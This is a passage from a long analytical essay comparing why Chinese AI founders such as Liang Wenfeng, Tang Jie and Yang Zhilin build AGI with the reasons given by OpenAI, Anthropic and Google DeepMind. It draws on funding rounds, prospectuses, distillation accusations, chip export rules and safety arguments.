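One explanation is that the founders don't much believe in catastrophe, which fits Liang quite well but Yang and Tang less well. Liang treats the singularity as an old prophecy that was wrong about the pace. When an investor raised hallucination, which he could easily have discussed as a safety problem, he called it a product problem. Yang accepts that AGI could threaten humanity but thinks people can manage the risk. Tang wouldn't need constraints that keep pace with his models if he thought more capable models were harmless.

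Another possibility is that founders leave safety to the state. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and a founder might reasonably conclude that officials will decide what is safe. But the assessment mostly covers what a chatbot says, including on political subjects, so it would be a poor substitute for testing whether a model can escape human control. There is little direct evidence that the founders think this way. Chen said companies should defend society, and Tang argued for openness while officials were considering restrictions.

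Reluctance to speak is easier to document, at least at DeepSeek. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, notes that the company doesn't publish long manifestos or send its executives to global summits. She also writes that Beijing has spent years trying to bury Chen's subject. Liang's reaction to the leak, which Fortune reported, suggests that he dislikes publicity too. But he thought his meeting with the investors was private, so a dislike of publicity doesn't explain why he didn't mention danger there.

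People in China can also talk publicly about AI catastrophe. A text on the website of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research calls for governments to register AI systems above certain levels of capability and to set red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The same text predicts that AI will offer at least a hundred times the business opportunity of the PC era, so the institute evidently doesn't think that talk of danger has to put investors off.

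The proposal would also require registration of open-source copies and derivatives, which a lab can't recall to shut them down. A founder who said that AGI might need an off switch would have to explain why he publishes models without one, which may be why an open lab would prefer to discuss something else.

ChinaTalk offers a simpler explanation, that AGI looks far away to a lab that is behind. Liang doesn't sound hurried, and a lab that is behind has an interest in believing that the race is far from over. Asked how long AGI would take, he said that Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, or even that year, but that this still wouldn't be AGI. He gave no date for AGI itself, which he thinks needs continual learning. Zhang Bo showed a similar attitude when he advised that company leaders needn't think as far ahead as conscious machines.

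This explanation is a flawed reason for calm, since a dangerous AGI built in California would also endanger people elsewhere. But it accounts for the timing better than the others do. Tang made safety a research priority within a month of releasing GLM-5.2, which many people thought had reached the frontier. Moonshot removed the cyberattack material from a model that would otherwise have scored 90.5% on the hacking test. There would have been much less point in doing so for a model that scored 33%. If distance is the main reason for the silence, Liang should have more to say about danger once DeepSeek has a model that can learn continually.

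## Does the labs' conduct fit the reasons they give?

A founder's conduct is usually better evidence of his motives than his words, but one act can serve several motives. Liang Wenfeng would want more chips whether he was curious about intelligence, loyal to China or hoping to get rich. The best evidence for a stated reason is something a founder might well do if he had that reason and almost certainly wouldn't do otherwise.

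A made-up example shows how a founder's actions can be better evidence of his motives than his statements. Suppose we think a founder is as likely as not to put research before profit. If 95% of founders who put research first would say so in an interview, and 90% of the others would say the same, then hearing him say it hardly changes the odds. If 10% of those who put research first would turn down money for the sake of research, and only 1% of the others would, then seeing him do it raises the odds that he puts research first to ten to one.

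### What DeepSeek did with its fame

After R1, DeepSeek passed up easy revenue and spent time on problems that no customer had raised, as we would expect if Liang puts research before profit. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a Chinese report from about March 2026, says that DeepSeek's researchers worked on getting more out of each chip and on new model designs. They also tried odder ideas, such as turning text into images before a model processes it, and consulted neuroscientists. Between early 2025 and that report, Zhipu released five model versions aimed at agents and coding, MiniMax four and Moonshot three. DeepSeek updated its models less often, and V3.2 ranked only twelfth by use in OpenClaw, a popular agent program.

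DeepSeek's working hours are unusual too. Most employees leave between six and seven in the evening, and they have no formal performance reviews or deadlines. Liang thinks people can do at most six to eight hours of high-quality work a day, and that tired researchers waste chips. His argument is about efficiency, so the short hours are as consistent with ambition as with curiosity.

The strongest evidence is from 2023, when Liang met a few investors and proposed a cap on their returns, similar to OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. None of them invested. The proposal cost him outside money when his lab was new, and a founder who mainly wanted to raise funds wouldn't have made it. But he could do without their money because High-Flyer was funding the lab. A cap on investors' returns also doesn't limit what the founder earns.

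### Why Liang took outside money after all

DeepSeek took no outside money for three years, then raised about 150 billion yuan in roughly half a year. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) attributes the change mainly to staff departures. DeepSeek's V4 paper listed nearly 300 authors and marked only ten, about 3%, as having left. But those who had left by then included Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, who reportedly joined ByteDance. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, went to Tencent.

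DeepSeek's employees had options, but nobody knew what the options were worth. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed, so researchers there could look up the price of their shares. According to labindex, Liang was already trying to establish a valuation by about March. The first funding round set one, and at that valuation a new 5% option pool was worth about 17.5 billion yuan on paper. For a company of 200 or 300 people, that is an average of roughly 60 to 90 million yuan each, though the pool presumably also has to cover future recruits.

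So the money went partly to keeping researchers, which a research-minded founder would want. The spending also shows that curiosity and relaxed hours weren't enough to keep all of them.

An investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the capital markets. He replied, in The Low Down's translation, "I now think we can do both." His other remarks in that session, about the need to survive and about great companies with aims beyond profit, explain why he thinks a mission and revenue can coexist. He added that DeepSeek makes trade-offs about which revenue to pursue, when, how much and how. If he meant this, DeepSeek should accept revenue that takes little of its researchers' time, such as API sales, and turn down revenue that takes more.

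DeepSeek's accounts fit Liang's stated reasons quite well. Huxiu reports that the company had revenue of about 475 million yuan from January to July 2026, ten times as much as in all of 2025, and a net loss of about 715 million. But its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, close to the theoretical margin DeepSeek published in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Liang's remark to the investors that a very high profit margin would be abnormal. He could reply that gross margin leaves out research costs, and that the company as a whole was losing money.

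By September, DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached about $1 billion (6.7 billion yuan), or about 560 million yuan a month. That is more than it had earned in the first seven months combined. Either sales grew extraordinarily fast that summer or the two figures measure different things.

### The terms DeepSeek set

Liang gave outside shareholders very little power, as we would expect if he wanted to protect research from their impatience. Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he kept control of the company by putting up 40% of the first round himself. Most outsiders, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they couldn't sell their stakes for five years. The state's AI fund had a tiny stake but was the only outside institution that held shares directly and could vote.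 Liang still held more than 75% of the company in July, counting his indirect stake.

Investors who accepted these terms could not later force Liang to have DeepSeek make more products. But the same terms would suit a founder who simply liked control, so they are stronger evidence that he can keep his promise than of why he made it.

The second round, which DeepSeek paused after the leak, closed on 22 October. Its target had risen from at least 10 billion yuan to 100 billion, but the pre-money valuation stayed at 500 billion. The existing owners therefore gave up a sixth of the company, instead of the seventh they would have given up at a valuation of 600 billion. Liang doesn't seem to have been trying to get the highest price, since so many investors wanted to take part that he could probably have asked for more.

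DeepSeek is now preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. It has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities and could list in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Liang had told the first investors that he hadn't founded the company to list it. That may be true, since his reasons could have changed in the three years since he founded it. Even if he bought none of the second round, he would still own more than 60%, so public shareholders couldn't easily push him towards short-term products either.

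DeepSeek has made small exceptions to its narrow focus. In August it bought about 141 million yuan of shares in the robot maker Unitree, and it planned to lead an investment in a second robotics company, although Liang puts robots last on his roadmap. The Unitree purchase was about 0.1% of the money he raised and took hardly any of his researchers' time.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told the stock exchange

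Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish accounts before they listed in January 2026. A prospectus is a better source than an interview in one respect, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in it. The broker uSMART summarised Zhipu's figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Loss per yuan of revenue |
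|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 143.7 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 788.0 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,958.0 | 9.5 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 2,357.9 | 12.4 |

Zhipu's losses grew much faster than its sales, and Caixin Global (2025) attributes the losses to sharply rising development costs. A founder seeking short-term profit would not have spent like this, but one who wanted to dominate a future market or just keep up with rivals might have.

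Zhipu said it would spend about 70% of its net proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, on research into general-purpose models. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reported that MiniMax planned to put about 90% into research and development. These high shares are weak evidence of motive, because a company that sells models has to develop them whatever its founder thinks about AGI.

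Going public doesn't show that the founders had turned to commerce either, because both companies needed money quickly. A commentary on Stockopedia said they were listing unusually early, partly because tensions between China and the US had reduced venture funding. The net proceeds of Zhipu's listing, about HK$4.2 billion, would have covered less than a year of losses at its 2025 rate.

MiniMax reported a net loss of 12.76 billion yuan for 2025, but China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) gives an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion. Most of the difference comes from an accounting rule. Before a company lists, it may have to record some investors' shares as a debt. When those shares become more valuable, the debt grows and the company reports a loss, though it pays out no cash. The adjusted loss is still about three and a half times MiniMax's revenue of 539 million yuan.

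Davis Polk, the law firm that advised MiniMax on its listing, describes the company as working towards AGI through its mission, "Intelligence with Everyone". MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists companion apps, a video generator and a general agent among its consumer products. Companion apps put a model in the hands of many ordinary people but aren't an obvious step to AGI, so MiniMax's conduct fits the aim of reaching everyone better than the aim of building AGI.

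### Tang's "Touch High" letter

Tang Jie went further than the prospectus in his July 2026 "Touch High" letter to staff, which put AGI research ahead of short-term commerce. If he meant it, we should see Zhipu move people and chips from customers' projects to the plan's four research priorities and accept slower sales.

A sceptic can read the letter as a defence of the share price. Forkast dated it to 11 July. Three days earlier, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*, Zhipu had offered 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each. That was 7–13% below the day's close, which implies a close of about HK$1,826. The shares had already fallen nearly 40% from their 22 June peak of HK$2,980.

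The letter would have been useful to Tang even if he didn't believe it. A company whose losses are many times its revenue can't justify a high valuation by its sales. Investors have to believe in something much bigger, and AGI is the obvious candidate. Telling them that short-term revenue comes second also gives them a reason to be patient with poor results.

But the timing is less suspicious than it looks, because the buyers had probably committed themselves before the letter came out. Zhipu sold the shares through an accelerated bookbuild, which usually finishes within a day or so. Tang may still have wanted to reassure the buyers. If he wrote the letter to support the share price, it didn't work for long, as Zhipu's shares closed at HK$484.80 on 20 October, about 70% below the bottom of the July range.

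Tang also had good reasons to write to his staff. His researchers could see DeepSeek's reputation for pure research, and the share sale had just given Zhipu far more money to spend. Zhipu was seeking about HK$31 billion, more than seven times what it had raised from its listing, for about half as many shares. The letter probably served both purposes. Zhipu has kept releasing models for programmers since then, so the plan hasn't visibly taken it away from its customers, but there are no accounts yet to show how it has divided its spending.

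### Moonshot's investors and prices

Yang Zhilin's fundraising doesn't conflict with his stated reasons, since he said from the start that AGI and products were both goals. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile. In June its revenue reached an annual rate of $300 million, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). A July round valued the company at about $30 billion, or 100 times that revenue. By October its valuation was $50 billion, and *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) gave the first quarter of 2027 as the date for the Hong Kong listing.

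The price of Kimi K3 is a better test of what Yang says about making AI accessible. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own "DeepSeek moment"* (O'Brien, 2026) cites Bank of America analysts who found that K3 cost more to use than any earlier Chinese model, though half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot evidently raised its price once it had a model that people would pay more for. Anyone can still download K3 for free, though few people have the machines to run it.

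China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) describes two other relevant decisions. Moonshot was talking to Microsoft, Amazon and Google about getting a share of their revenue if they hosted Kimi. Such a deal would recover some of the income a lab gives up by publishing its weights. Moonshot also had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China before filing for the listing. Yang argues for AGI on behalf of all humanity, but the move gives the Chinese government more control over his company. He may have had little choice if he wanted to raise money from public investors.

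### The distillation accusations

If the founders care about originality, they should publish new methods and avoid relying on rivals' models. They have published new methods, but the American accusations are that they also rely on rivals' models.

To distil a model, a lab sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and saves the answers, ideally with the steps that led to them. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be far cheaper than finding out how to teach the same skill from scratch, because somebody else has already built the stronger model.

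In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities". It accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but objected to competitors using it to acquire powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost. Lichtenberg reports that in July White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build K3. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

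Beijing called the claims "groundless", but neither O'Brien nor Lichtenberg quotes a reply from the labs. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their base model had learned from the web, which by then contained a lot of AI-written text. Their reply covers only R1, not what DeepSeek did later.

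The labs also have some American support. In the letter they signed in July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta defended distillation as a long-standing research technique that people shouldn't confuse with theft.

Anthropic can see its own records, so it can tell better than anyone else outside the labs who was asking Claude so many questions. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it can count exchanges more easily than it can show what a lab did with the answers. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would produce 200 billion tokens. That is only slightly more than DeepSeek's service generated on one day in February 2025, and far too little to train a large model from scratch. But it would be a lot of material for the later stages of training, when a lab teaches a model to reason or use tools.

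A Chinese lab has a strong motive to get this material cheaply. Liang told his investors that high-quality labelled data cost as much in China as in America and that DeepSeek couldn't afford the amounts American labs use. But he probably wouldn't have had half his core researchers labelling data by hand if DeepSeek had been getting everything it needed from Claude.

### The work distillation can't explain

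An API returns a model's answers but reveals little about the model's design, so DeepSeek can't have copied MLA from a closed model's answers, and Moonshot can't have copied Kimi Linear that way either. Both labs published their designs under their own names, so other researchers could check them.

Another example is DeepSeek's work on "manifold-constrained hyper-connections" (mHC), a method for keeping training stable. Liang co-authored the paper. In an ordinary language model, each layer adds its result to a single stream of numbers that runs through the whole network. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance had proposed earlier, use several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. But small errors in the mixing build up. If each of 60 layers makes the signal 10% larger, it ends up about 300 times as large (1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304), and training can fail.

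DeepSeek's solution was to require the numbers in each mixing table to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Suppose two streams carry 10 and 2, and the table keeps 70% of each stream in place and sends 30% to the other. The streams then carry 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. The total stays the same however many layers mix the streams this way, so the signal can't explode in this way.

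This is original work in Liang's sense, although it starts from another Chinese company's idea. It doesn't refute the accusations of distillation, because a lab can design its own model and still train it partly on Claude's answers. So far the evidence for original design is much better than the evidence against distillation.

### The squeeze of November 2026

Reports in late November offered a rough test of how much the labs depended on American models and chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new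 design made it as good as models three or four times its size.

The second pressure was on chips. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, which meant they didn't have to import them. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. That is less than 4% of what Liang said DeepSeek had in May.

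The new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, so Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The News International. KIberblick cites a report that chips abroad had been crucial to K3.

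In October, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated that their lag behind the best American models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if they lost all access to distillation. If the report is right, they believed distillation was saving them three to six months. This is awkward for Liang's case against following, and for his boast about using one-twentieth of the Americans' compute. A lab that learns from a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute used to train that model, but doesn't count it in its own total.

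All these accounts come from anonymous sources, and an insider explaining a late model might prefer to blame Washington. But an insider had no obvious reason to invent a dependence on distillation, since it supports Anthropic's accusation. Even the pessimistic estimate puts DeepSeek only nine months behind, and no lab could get that close through distillation without a good deal of skill of its own.

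### DeepSeek's bet on Huawei

In May, Liang described DeepSeek's purchase of 16,000 Huawei chips mainly as help with Huawei's software. Huxiu has since reported that DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend chips, at least ten times as many. By September, Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for each chip. At that price, the chips alone would cost at least 40 billion yuan, over a quarter of what DeepSeek has raised. Huawei engineers now work in DeepSeek's offices, and DeepSeek may begin pretraining a model on the chips by the end of the year.

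DeepSeek risks far more with this training than it does by talking of a historic mission. If the training fails, the company could lose months while it is trying to catch up. Moonshot, whose founder says little about the nation, rented Nvidia chips abroad for as long as it could.

But Huawei's first allocation covers only a tenth of the plan, and DeepSeek is still looking for more Nvidia chips. The November rule also gives even a purely selfish lab a reason to want a supplier that Washington can't cut off. DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek is designing its own chip, which Liang had told the investors he didn't need to do. Worry about supply explains both decisions at least as well as patriotism does.

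### What each audience wants to hear

The founders' reasons change somewhat with their listeners. A researcher choosing between DeepSeek and a technology giant knows that the giant can pay more, so Liang has to offer something else, such as curiosity and freedom. In a report summarised by labindex, a person close to DeepSeek said that those who stay "still have some idealism". Talk of curiosity may therefore help to select staff as well as attract them. If so, it can become true of the lab even if the founder had mixed motives for saying it.

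Investors want to know that the company will survive and that success would be worth a lot, so founders told them about API revenue and AGI. Foreign developers want a model that nobody can take away from them, and Tang and Yan Junjie promised them openness.

On 17 June 2026 the Shanghai exchange published listing guidance for AI companies that don't yet make a profit. According to DoNews, a company must develop its own large models and show a clear technical advantage or lead a national AI project. It must also disclose how often people download its models from the main online communities. A founder who wants to list in Shanghai, as MiniMax and DeepSeek both do, now has a financial reason to talk about original technology, and even to publish weights. Liang made his case for originality two years before this guidance existed, so he can't have been responding to it.

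### Which statements cost something

What Liang said about research in 2023 is better evidence of his motives than what he says about it now, because in 2023 his lack of interest in profit lost him venture capitalists' money. By July 2026 DeepSeek's managers were telling prospective investors that it would concentrate on frontier research, and investors were competing to invest, so the claim had become a selling point. Tang's letter, written in the same month as those talks, is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been three years earlier.

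| Statement | What the founder or lab gave up | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liang: research comes before profit | Outside funding in 2023; easy consumer revenue in 2025 | High-Flyer could pay for the lab |
| Liang: China needs to make its own chips work | Engineers' time, and perhaps 40 billion yuan or more | Washington may cut off Nvidia's chips |
| Yan: MiniMax will stay open until AGI | Nothing yet for openness itself, though he pledged 5% of his shares and his salary | MiniMax was raising money after its shares crashed |
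| Tang: AI should stay open to everyone | Possibly some goodwill in Beijing | Zhipu sells to foreign developers |
| Tang: AGI comes before short-term commerce | Nothing visible yet | Zhipu's share price was falling |
| Yang: to give up AGI is to cap civilisation | Nothing | It is a good reason to fund Moonshot |

The last row doesn't mean Yang is insincere. He founded a company to build AGI, and his argument for AGI didn't require him to give anything up. A test could come if Moonshot's listing goes ahead and K4 is a year late, because he would then have to choose between spending on the next model and showing his new shareholders a profit.

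## How do their reasons differ from those of Western labs?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three leading Western labs, also talk about discovery and benefits to humanity. But OpenAI and Anthropic began with an argument that is rare among the Chinese founders, that AGI could be very dangerous and so somebody careful needed to be at the frontier when it arrived. Part of the contrast comes from the sources. The Western labs have published charters and long essays, whereas most of the Chinese founders' reasons come from interviews and one leaked meeting, where people talk less about principle and more about whatever they are asked.

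### OpenAI, from research institute to "personal AGI"

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it wanted to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, thought human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage and that nobody could predict when it would come. When it did, they wanted the world to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become one. Their reasoning assumes that other leading labs might not do the same.

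The wording of OpenAI's announcement has changed slightly. A day after it came out, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as calling for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The page now has "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely", so readers who rely on it will slightly underestimate how much the founders talked about safety.

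OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's impact on society, because advocacy alone would be insufficient. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

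Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, now puts more weight on access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says he would rather people hold power in a decentralised way than have a handful of companies control superintelligence, and he wants to give general AI to as many people as possible. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed three goals in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Liang Wenfeng has a similar plan to use each model to speed up work on the next, but Altman and Pachocki give a safety reason for theirs, which is that researchers will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment.

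Neither 2026 statement repeats the promise to help a rival. But Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further, and he and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development. A critic of OpenAI's revised mission, quoted by Fortune (2026) in February, pointed out that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Altman's principles don't solve this, because he says OpenAI may change them as long as it explains how and why.

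### Anthropic's case for building what it fears

In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that he and his co-founders had concluded while working at OpenAI that models would have huge effects if they kept improving with scale. They had also concluded that models were hard to control because they were unpredictable. "We really needed to get it right," he said.

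Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why safety research meant building large models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require tests on them.

Anthropic admitted that a safety lab faces a difficult trade-off. It might speed up the technology it worries about, but if it is too cautious it will only study systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Its job would then be to collect evidence of this and warn the world, so that development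 could stop. Anthropic's reason for building AI would no longer apply in that scenario, whereas Yang Zhilin's argument for AGI doesn't include any condition under which it would cease to apply.

Amodei also argues that democracies should stay ahead in AI. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended American chip restrictions for this purpose. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both it and the US would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help them build better AI.

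He connected the two arguments in an interview that ChinaTalk published the following month. If American labs were two years ahead, he said, they could spend perhaps six months of that time making their systems safe and still stay ahead, but if the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. He thought two years was the largest lead anyone could hope for.

China still hasn't obtained millions of the best chips. In May 2026 Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips. Yet DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put their lag at only three to six months in October, so a six-month pause in America would use up the whole lead. Even if losing access to distillation increased the lag to nine months, as they feared, the pause would leave a lead of only three. The American labs' unreleased models may give them a longer lead, but chip restrictions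 have clearly given them less time than Amodei hoped.

In 2026 Amodei asked governments to do more. In a January essay, according to Semafor's summary, he urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Later that year, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "now clearly here" and that the government should regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed.

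If Congress passed such a law, all American companies would have to meet the same standard, so it would matter less which one was the most careful. Amodei doesn't think this would work between the US and China, because no authority governs both.

### Who speaks for Google DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stopped running the lab on 5 August 2026. He became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the lab and reports to Pichai. Hassabis still advises the lab and also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. ChinaTalk's essay on Liang's leaked meeting is wrong that he "has resigned from Google".

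Hassabis sounds more like the Chinese founders than Altman or Amodei does. He told his staff that he had been working towards AGI his whole life and hoped for a new age of "discovery and wonder". He believes the most important use of AI is to improve human health, and wants it to help cure diseases like cancer. Yang has said much the same, but Hassabis has achieved more. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

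AlphaFold is excellent evidence that AI can be a tool for science. But Yang's case depends on the claim that science needs AGI, which AlphaFold supports less well because it is a specialised system.

Hassabis also told his staff that it was critical to get the next steps right so that AGI goes well for humanity, which is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic say. Pichai's message the same day was more commercial. He wrote about wanting to stay at the frontier, but also about earnings, demand for Gemini and its number of users. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini, but neither message includes his reasons for building AGI, which are less well known than Hassabis's.

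### The argument that a careful lab should build it

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Somebody will build AGI before long, whether or not we do.
2. The result depends on who builds it, and we would build or use it better than those who would otherwise lead.
3. Only a lab at the frontier can have much influence on the result.
4. Our influence will do more good than we do harm by speeding up the race.
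5. So we should build it.

The claim that AGI is inevitable gets the most attention. Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to suppress, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was justifying his commitment to a race by saying that others would go ahead anyway. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks that talking about China so adversarially makes a good outcome less likely.

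The claim that somebody will build AGI anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because every lab that builds it for this reason gives its rivals the same reason. Even if the claim is true, a new lab can make AGI arrive sooner. If its work brings AGI forward from 2032 to 2030, everyone has two fewer years to prepare, and the lab has to be careful enough to make up for that. Anthropic recognised this problem in 2023, when it said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress.

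Every lab can claim to be better than the alternative, but they can't all be right. OpenAI's founders wanted an institution that would put humanity first, but a few years later some of its researchers left and founded Anthropic. OpenAI's promise to help a more advanced rival was valuable partly because it addressed this problem. A lab that cares more about who builds AGI than about winning should be willing to step aside for a better one. But OpenAI would still be the one to judge whether the rival was careful enough.

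Anthropic's case that safety researchers need frontier models was strong in 2023, when few people outside the big companies could study a large model closely. Chinese labs have since weakened it by publishing their models. A university with enough money for chips can now look inside a model only months behind the best, without training one. But only a frontier lab can study the most capable models and decide when to release them.

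### Why the Chinese founders can mostly do without it

In its introduction to Liang's 2024 interview, ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. A founder who wants to know whether thinking is really a language process can pursue AGI for that reason, without claiming to be more careful than Altman or believing that somebody else will build it if he doesn't.

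Liang's argument for originality is similar. It requires somebody in China to invent new methods, but it would be just as sound if Moonshot invented them. Lin Junyang's wish to help people whose languages other models left out does depend on what rivals do, since an Urdu speaker wouldn't need Qwen if an American model already worked well in Urdu. But the accusation is only that rivals neglected these speakers, which is much less serious than accusing them of recklessness with a dangerous technology.

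This makes the Chinese case simpler but incomplete, because curiosity is a weak reason to build something that might kill a lot of people. OpenAI and Anthropic at least explain why anyone who fears AGI would build it. Of the Chinese founders, only Yang has really tried to explain this, arguing that the risks are manageable and the benefits too great to give up.

Some Chinese statements come close to the Western argument. Liang told Yu Lili in 2024 that "China inevitably needs people to stand at the technical frontier." OpenAI's Charter similarly says that those who stand back from the frontier can't do enough. But OpenAI was worried about what AGI might do to society, while Liang's concern was that Chinese engineers would keep getting their information second-hand.

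Yang has said that whoever makes a model creates a worldview. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he also said that training models on many languages and cultures would inevitably influence people's values and perspectives. If so, it matters who trains the models. Yang concludes that labs differ from each other, which is a reason to have many of them, but he doesn't say that Moonshot's values are safer than OpenAI's.

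Tang Jie's staff memo of July 2026 comes closest to the Western labs' reasoning. If openness makes AI safer, as he argued there, a frontier lab that publishes its models should make the world safer than one that doesn't. This argument distinguishes between developers by what they do with the weights, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Tang's judgement more than Amodei's. Yan Junjie's view that nobody should own AGI has the same advantage.

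Hassabis holds almost the opposite view. According to ChinaTalk's essay, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, he is still convinced that powerful technology should stay in the hands of those who understand it best. Altman is now somewhere in between. He writes that OpenAI was wrong to worry about releasing GPT-2's weights, and he wants everyone to have AGI, but OpenAI still provides its best models only as a service. That kind of access gives users little control, as people learned when they lost Fable 5 in June.

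### The reasons side by side

The table gives one example of each reason a lab's leaders have offered. A dash means the reason doesn't appear in their main statements, though people at the lab may well believe it. The phrases for the Chinese labs come from the interviews, letters and talks discussed in earlier sections.

| Lab | Curiosity | Benefit | Safety | National or democratic advantage | Commerce | Openness or access |
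|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | AGI that "benefits all of humanity", in OpenAI's Charter | "research required to make AGI safe", in the same Charter | – | "Accelerate the economy", from Altman and Pachocki | AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", from Altman |
| Anthropic | – | "AI's biggest humanitarian benefits", in medicine, from Amodei | "necessary to do safety research" on frontier systems, from Anthropic | "keeping democratic nations at the forefront", from Amodei | – | – |
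| Google DeepMind | "discovery and wonder", from Hassabis | "improve human health", from Hassabis | "get the next steps right", from Hassabis | – | Gemini "in high demand", from Pichai | – |
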